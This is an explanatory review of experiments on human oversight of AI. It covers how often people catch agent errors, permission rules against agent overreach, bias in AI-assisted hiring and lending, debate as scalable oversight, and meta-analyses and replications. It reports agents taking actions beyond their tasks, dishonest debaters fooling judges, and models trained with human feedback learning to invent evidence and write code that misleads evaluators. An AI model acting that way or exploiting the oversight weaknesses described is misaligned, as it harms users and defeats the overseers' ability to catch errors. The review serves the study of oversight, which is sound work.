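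Two results suggest ways to improve checking. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. Feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and one participant said the results made them suspect "a trap". The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't separate these explanations. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful for a short time. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because only six participants were in the group with a correct task in between.

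After finding that people missed errors in a long record of an agent's steps, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster, with a standardised effect of 0.65, but the effect on accuracy was only 0.18. The study was too small to rule out a substantial gain or loss in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before, with an effect of 0.85. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Showing more of that process may therefore reassure people without helping them find the mistake.

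### Rules written in advance

If people approve commands carelessly one at a time, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

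The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, to 44 people for a decision. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. During the day, they decided whether to allow each action that fell under "ask".

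People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. This is very close to the hypothetical overseer with a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The 59.6% figure depends on what counts as overreach. One of the seven actions counted as overreach was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. Without that action, the share of overreach they blocked rises to 68%.

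The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people helped by the AI model (3.2 to 25.8).

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. No task that day required access to private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have interfered with any task. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 later let the agent read private messages.

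The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but after subtracting the time spent writing them, they saved only about 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control did not indicate how much of the agent's misbehavior they failed to stop.

Yan preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The preregistered directional predictions failed. Yan later added a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, under which only the difference between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant.

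The software at first assigned people to the three arrangements at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, and later recruits may differ from earlier ones. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2. The later recruits therefore did not create the difference, though only 16 of these 94 participants wrote rules.

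When the AI model filtered out routine actions, overreach rose from 39% to 70% of the actions people saw. These people blocked 53.9% of the overreach they saw, slightly less than the 59.6% among people who saw every action. The groups are too small to show that the filter made people worse, but the result does not support the hope that people will catch more overreach once a filter has removed the routine cases.

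### Decisions about people

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose between a statistical model's recommendation and another person's, which were almost identical. The researchers randomly assigned 184 participants to a group that could change the recommendation and 108 to a group that had to accept it.

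People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Being able to adjust it also made them more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their changes made the predictions slightly less accurate, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04). The p-value is close to the usual threshold, so the true loss could easily be even smaller, though the study found no evidence that the adjustments improved accuracy.

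Participants were also slightly less likely to adjust a recommendation when it was badly wrong (60%, against 64% for the others), and the adjustments they made to these recommendations were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but the profiles may often have contained no sign of the error. A large error here means that a pupil did much better or worse than the recommendation predicted, and participants had no more information about the pupil than the model did. All participants also saw the same 20 profiles, and only about a quarter of these had large errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence against oversight by people who have the same information as the model than against oversight by people who know more.

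The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and gave some of them an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

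In this experiment, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI shifted their choices against Italian applicants. Its effect on gender bias is less clear. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The conference paper reports that the discriminatory AI turned this into a bias against women. The detailed analysis in the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes a smaller advantage for women overall, and a reversal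 only among male professionals.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, since the AI still influenced people who had been warned and were free to choose. The finding that people followed both AI systems equally is weaker evidence, because they hardly followed either. Even when an AI gave one applicant its strongest possible advantage, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When advice has so little influence, an experiment is unlikely to show that people resist bad advice more than good, even if they do.

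The professionals also did worse than the AI alone. Borrowers chosen by bankers using the generic AI repaid an average of 110 units on a loan of 100, while the AI's preferred borrowers repaid 120. Borrowers chosen by bankers without AI repaid 109, which was not significantly better than choosing at random. The AI's figure is probably too high, because the researchers developed the models with data from the same applicants and kept no separate test set. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations.

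People in other experiments have followed biased advice much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one in which participants chose among equally qualified applicants of different races. When the AI was severely biased, they selected its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. Because the applicants were equally qualified, the AI's recommendation may have been the main difference between them. In Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect advice affected their judgments. A regulator therefore can't assume that people defer to machines at a standard rate, and would need to measure the rate for the decision in question.

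### What random assignment can settle

When researchers assign people to arrangements at random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the kind of people in them. Sele and Chugunova can therefore say that the option to adjust made people choose the model more often, and Yan's original sample is good evidence that the rules as designed gave weaker protection. Random assignment doesn't show which part of an arrangement caused the difference. Yan's rules changed when people decided, how broad each decision was and which actions they saw later, so a version with narrower categories might work better. Anthropic, by contrast, had all of its testers review prompts by hand and had the classifier judge the same commands, so its experiment didn't test what happens when people switch from one system to the other.

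Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than they would be in a useful product. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the agent's actions went too far, and the agent in *Looks Fine to Me* wrote faulty code in four tasks out of six. People who see errors this often have a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's test was closer to real work, with only one dangerous command in a whole session, and it had the lowest hit rate. The tasks and participants differed too much between experiments to tell how much of that low rate was due to errors being rare.

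Artificial stakes probably have the opposite effect, because they give participants less reason to be careful. Nobody in Yan's experiment could lose money or private messages, and a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Yan's participants also earned the same however carefully they worked, which can make the problem worse. The Joint Research Centre paid for good choices, but a small bonus is unlike responsibility for a real loan. But people who know that a researcher is watching may be more careful than usual.

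Nobody measured the size of these influences, so a regulator can't adjust 13.6% or 59.6% to get a hit rate for real work. The comparisons between groups may be more reliable. If a simulated bank account made all of Yan's participants equally careless, approving each action could still work better than writing rules when the account is real. But with their own money at risk, more people might choose "never" instead of "ask", and writing rules could then work better.

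## Experiments in which AI helps people supervise AI

In the experiments so far, people missed errors they could have caught with more care. Some AI work is harder to oversee because nobody available has the knowledge or the time to judge it unaided. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and many of their proposals use AI to help the overseer. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Debate rests on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one.

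To test these methods, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judges can't. Most early human experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Readers with unlimited time had already agreed on the answers, which gave researchers an answer key. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees little or none of it and has to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

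### Debates about short stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for the right answer and a wrong answer to each of about 1,470 questions. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quotes the writers had selected for each side raised this to 72–74%. Adding the written arguments as well did not raise it further (68–72%).

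One possible reason was that neither writer could reply to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also kept only the better-performing half of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. These judges answered correctly 72.2% of the time with the debate and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotes, which was not a significant difference.

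*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result. Its 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges answered questions about a story they could not see, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

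The evidence for the ten-point gain is fairly weak. The p-value assumes that the sessions are independent, but a few people judged all of them, and some judges were much better than others. The researchers also started the consultancy sessions months after the debates had begun, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI debaters helped judges answer questions correctly. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. They trained 30 judges, selected 21, and collected 953 judgments on 47 questions.

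| Experiment | Judges | Comparator | Accuracy with comparator | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 | Story and quotes | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 16 | Story and quotes | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Up to 19 | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Up to 19 | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
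| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | 21 | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |

### Why the results differ

None of these experiments directly replicates another, and much of the disagreement between their results may come from what each one compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has quotes from both sides. The two later teams asked whether an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be lying. Debate could easily help in the second situation without helping in the first.

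How much debate appears to help can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a model as the judge and included "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate, so nearly all the gain came from hearing both sides. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so debate may have added something there.

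Access to the story probably mattered too. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could look for the answer themselves, so the arguments had less to add. Being able to question the debaters seems less important, since Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate with and without it.

The skill of the debaters could explain why AI debate failed in 2023 and worked in 2024. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used and seldom engaged with its opponent. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 fooled them only 13% of the time, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with a better liar. But the judges in the 2024 experiment had also gone through weeks of practice and selection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better debaters from that of better judges.

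### Newer experiments with human judges

Hiding a story from an overseer creates a gap in information, but an overseer may also lack expertise. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

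Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the 69% for the others. In an exploratory analysis, reading the arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. In a second study, people who searched the web to check a model's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

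Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer did worse. The researchers suggest that many succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

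Experience with a model may not teach people when to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. If they learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every session, but people overseeing real work may never see it.

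Debate may help people who start with a mistaken opinion, but the evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy, across 448 sessions of each. The benefits were largest for judges with mainstream views, who arguably needed the least correction.

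*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and roughly half began with a false belief about the topic. Each saw only one debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it at about 50%.

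This extends the earlier result to questions without a hidden text, but judges in the debate group were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With 92 people, the 95% interval around the debate group's 57.6% accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%, so these judges may have done no better than guessing. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, with a 95% interval from about 6 points lower to 24 points higher. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, which gave it more room to improve.

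Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model in their place. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, compared with 507 from people. The larger sample allows precise estimates of how those models judge, but it is weak evidence about people unless people and models respond to debate in the same way.

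In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge's results only partly predicted people's. The model judge was right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, while people were right 88% and 78% of the time. Both did better with debate, but the advantage was 22 percentage points for the model and only 10 for people. A laboratory that relied on the model judge would have predicted more than twice the benefit that people got.

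Carro and colleagues found that debate can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Some of these models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate than a person would. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

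The hope that debate will improve as models do also rests largely on experiments with model judges. Khan and colleagues tested debaters and consultants of many strengths, with GPT-4 Turbo as the main judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. None of these studies tested such a range of strengths with human judges. Tests on a model are direct evidence if a laboratory plans to use that model as the judge, but they don't support a claim about human oversight.

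### Training a model to win approval

Developers also use people's verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward a model for answers that people would rate highly. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, this training may teach the model to be convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge answers about QuALITY stories, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge code. For each task, people judged answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after training. One story model was trained on a general measure of human preference and another on a measure specific to the task. For code, the researchers rewarded passing two easy tests as a substitute for human approval.

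| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Hit rate on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 41% to 48% | 53% to 30% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 43% to 59% | 59% to 35% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31% to 46% | 70% to 52% |

The answers barely became more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the code written after training, so they did not seem less careful. That code was harder to read, and faulty programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The models that answered questions about stories became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

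Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive.

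The dispute leaves open how often ordinary training has this effect, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators did become worse at catching errors, whatever was wrong with the training. The same people can therefore have very different hit rates on two versions of a model, so a laboratory can't assume that a hit rate measured before training still holds afterwards. The debate experiments with human judges mostly avoid this problem, because their debaters had not trained against those judges. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters trained with a model judge learned to exploit it.

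### Using these results in a safety argument

A laboratory could cite these experiments in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They support the claim that debate can help non-experts, especially when the alternative is a single persuasive adviser and the debaters can show verified evidence. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a tool checked quotes against the story, so judges could trust the quotes it verified. The researchers note that without this tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot.

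The accuracy figures are harder to use, because half of the advisers in these experiments were arguing for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. Judges who are right 88% of the time, whichever answer is correct, would catch 44 of the 50 errors but reject 114 correct answers. If their verdict were final, 880 answers would be right, which is worse than using the model alone. If specialists instead re-examined the 158 rejected answers and judged them all correctly, the only errors left would be the six that the judges missed. Debate could therefore help decide which answers experts should check, even where it is too inaccurate to replace them.

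The laboratory could also act only on confident verdicts, but the right confidence threshold varies between experiments. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

None of these experiments establishes a hit rate for a laboratory's own work. Khan and colleagues' 953 judgments cover only 47 questions about short stories, and a quote that settles a question about a plot is easier to understand than a flaw in a long piece of research. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested critiques and similar aids on subtle, misleading errors. A laboratory could test its own non-expert judges on problems from its work that specialists have already solved, using the version of the model it plans to deploy. Where even the specialists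 don't know the answer, the laboratory can't score the judges and has to assume that success on easier problems carries over.

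## What pooled studies and replications show

A single experiment can't show whether its result holds for other tasks and people. A meta-analysis combines many studies to test this, and a replication repeats one study to check whether the result is the same.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, reported in 74 papers selected from 5,126. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an approver does.

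The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, a standardised effect with a correction for small samples. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). In the earlier example of a training course, where hit rates had a standard deviation of about 17 points, these effects would be a loss of about 4 points and a gain of about 11. Neither average depends on a few unusual results. Leaving out any one effect size, experiment or paper kept the first between −0.28 and −0.19.

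### Why the comparator decides the answer

One team in the meta-analysis gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Change from people alone | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
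| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

A company selling the hotel-review system could truthfully say that people do 14 points better with it. Its customer could gain another 4 points of accuracy, and save the reviewers' wages, by letting the AI decide alone. If the law requires a person to decide, it is useful to compare people using the AI with people working alone, because this shows whether the AI helps them. If the AI will run anyway and the question is whether to add an overseer, the comparison has to be with the AI alone.

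The average of −0.23 can't be used to answer either of these questions. In experiments where people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair was compared with people alone, which was a higher baseline than the AI. The average effect of adding a person to the AI should therefore be better than −0.23. The comparison also slightly understates the pair's relative performance when people and AI are closely matched, because chance partly determines which of them scores higher in the experiment, and using the higher score makes the baseline a little too high.

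Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 decisions right, and four of its errors do one unit of harm each while the fifth does 20. An overseer who corrects only the fifth error and introduces three new one-unit errors lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% but reduces the harm from 24 units to 7. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they prevent rare, very harmful errors. Their data can't show how often people do this. Some of the experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases would almost never have appeared.

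### When people added something

The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. I², the estimated share of variation between results that comes from something other than sampling error, was 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the two and 93.8% for the comparison with people alone. With so much variation, the average is a poor guide to how any particular arrangement will perform, so the characteristics associated with success or failure matter more.

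The strongest of these was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed either alone (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can recognise a wrong answer about a bird, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. Tasks were not randomly assigned to these two groups of experiments, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

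This result is discouraging for oversight of current systems. The newest experiments in the meta-analysis are from mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. An overseer who made decisions more accurate in 2022 may now make them less accurate, so a company that cites an old experiment needs to check whether the person or the AI is better at the task today.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19), but this average rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Oversight is closer to the first kind of task, because approving, rejecting and flagging are all choices between fixed options.

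The average effect did not differ significantly with the type of participant, or with whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts to people and others to the AI. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

### Missing studies

A meta-analysis can only include reported results, so its average will be too favourable if researchers tend not to report disappointing ones. A funnel plot checks for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, but they should fall evenly on both sides of the average. If the disappointing small studies are missing, the plot is lopsided. Egger's regression formally tests for this by checking whether less precise studies have larger effects.

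Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this for the comparison with the better of the two (p = 0.44). They point out that journals would be more likely to favour studies in which people and AI did well together, so publication bias is an unlikely explanation for a negative average. But for the comparison with people alone, less precise studies reported larger gains (p = 0.002), and a second test gave the same result. The gain of 0.64 is therefore probably too large. They left it uncorrected because the available corrections can overshoot, so its true size is unknown. Lopsided plots can also have causes other than publication bias, for example if small studies tend to use easier tasks.

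The pattern makes sense if most researchers set out to show that AI helps people. They would be disappointed if people did no better with AI than without it, but they might not be if people with AI did worse than the AI alone, because that wasn't the comparison they cared about. Product claims such as "our reviewers do better with AI" rest on the comparison between people with and without AI, which is the one that shows signs of bias.

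### People who learn whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyzed the same 74 studies. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they argue that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn. In a typical study, each participant completed one session of about 30 cases, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that included this outcome feedback.

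Results were somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), both measured against whichever did better, people or AI. The evidence for a difference was weak. The Bayes factor was 2.4, meaning the data were only 2.4 times as likely under models in which feedback mattered as under models in which it didn't.

The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers.

| AI explained its answers | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
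|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Here the Bayes factor was 21. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Explanations may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, until people have seen enough outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. That would also account for why explanations seemed to have no effect on average in the original meta-analysis.

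The 24 effect sizes come from ten studies at most, and none of the 74 studies tested the same task with and without feedback. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis controlling for each of the original meta-analysis's other characteristics, one at a time, and the direction of the effect did not change. They still describe the results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, feedback taught people to distrust an always-wrong assistant, which is consistent with feedback itself having an effect.

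Learning can also hinder oversight. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case, participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That raises accuracy, but someone who has learned that the AI is usually right may be less likely to catch the occasional serious error. A company that relies on this research would also have to show that its overseers find out how their decisions turned out.

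Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that many experiments on AI advice can't support claims about human bias because even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the right answer. The pupil profiles in Sele and Chugunova's experiment may have had this problem. Hit rates in such tests depend partly on what the researchers chose to show participants.

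### How often researchers repeat a study

Much of the evidence on people supervising machines comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technology. In *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025) examined 550 studies from a leading journal in the field. Replication was a stated aim in 8.59% of the studies they coded. A fifth of these were direct replications, which repeat the original method, and a quarter were conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way. The rest repeated the original method and added something new.

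About three-quarters of the replications shared at least one author with the original study. The percentages Doane and colleagues give for each type are consistent with a total of 41 replications, so independent teams produced only about ten in five years, across every topic the journal covers. A team that repeats its own study can rule out a fluke, but it is less likely than an independent team to notice that the result comes from a mistake in its software or an unstated feature of its procedure.

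Older surveys give very different replication rates because they count different things. In *Is Once Enough?* (2014), Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues reviewed 891 papers on human-computer interaction from 2008 to 2010 and found 28 replications, or 3%, of which three followed the original study closely. Half of the 28 found the original effect again, seven had mixed results and three failed. They also cite an earlier study that tracked eight 1991 papers from *Human Factors* for sixteen years. It found that other papers later repeated 50–75% of them in some form, but it counted mostly conceptual replications. An old, influential finding may therefore have many loose confirmations even though few new papers set out to repeat earlier work.

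A successful conceptual replication suggests that an idea holds beyond the original method, but if the replication fails, researchers can blame the changes they made to the method and keep the original claim. Direct replications test a claim more strictly, though researchers can still dispute the results.

### A failed replication

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) describes a well-known experiment in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They had to keep the milk hot enough to be safe without burning it, and could control a pump by hand or leave it to the automation. The researchers made the pump or its display inaccurate in some sessions, and asked people how much they trusted the pump.

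Muir had predicted that trust in a machine rests first on predictability (it behaves consistently), then on dependability (it can be relied on) and finally on faith (it will cope with new situations). The experiment suggested nearly the reverse. Ratings of faith best predicted overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Later researchers cited this result widely and built on it in newer theories of trust.

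The experiment had six participants, all male engineering students. With six people, a correlation has to be above 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have reached significance only if the study overestimated it.

Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. Three let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points Lee examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. Lee then ran a shorter version with 12 engineering students, half of them women, and excluded two. Dependability again came first, though faith was the best predictor at the end of training.

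FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Lee and colleagues as failed. Two later experiments on the same simulated plant also found that dependability came first, followed by predictability and faith. None of these replications supports Muir's prediction or the original result.

It is harder to say why the results differed. Students in the original experiment left the pump on automatic for only 12% of the time, compared with 64% in Lee's first experiment and 27% in the second. Lee suggests that people had become used to automation by 2018. The original team also paid a bonus and Lee did not, and culture may have played a part. Lee also had to guess some of the plant's settings, and the new program's default pump rate was 20 litres per second, while a picture in the original paper showed 80. Some of Lee's participants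 did not notice the errors they were supposed to react to.

The replication had nine participants, enough to cast doubt on a result from six but too few to establish a new order with any confidence. Lee had calculated that ten people would give at least 80% power, assuming the original effect was as large as reported. If the original study exaggerated the effect, the power was lower. Dependability and predictability were also so closely correlated at two of the four points that the analysis could not properly separate them.

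Some of the original findings replicated better. Errors in the display again lowered trust, and again people who trusted the automation used it more, with a correlation of 0.31. But that correlation comes from 324 ratings by nine people, analyzed as if the ratings were independent, so it looks more precise than it is.

People who trusted the automation more also monitored it less, which is the finding most relevant to oversight. Lee's first experiment measured trust, performance and use of the pump, so it did not retest this finding. A developer could reasonably worry that overseers will scrutinize a trusted system less, but should not design their training around a fixed sequence of faith, dependability and predictability.

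### Small samples and shrinking effects

Small samples were still common long after 1996. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022) reviewed nine meta-analyses of human-robot interaction, most of them from 2020 and 2021. The median number of participants per study was 21, 22, 29 or 37, depending on the topic, while the true effects seemed to be small or moderate. With 22 people split into two groups, the observed difference has to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations to be significant.

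These sample sizes give good reason to suspect effect inflation, but measuring it requires repeating the study with far more people and comparing the effect sizes. Hornbæk and colleagues found one such case in research on how people read graphs. The original study had reported an effect of either 0.79 or 1.58, depending on the estimation method. A later team recruited people online and found an effect of about 0.13. They described the two results as consistent because both were statistically significant, even though the original effect was between 6 and 12 times as large. The change from a laboratory to the internet may account for part of the gap.

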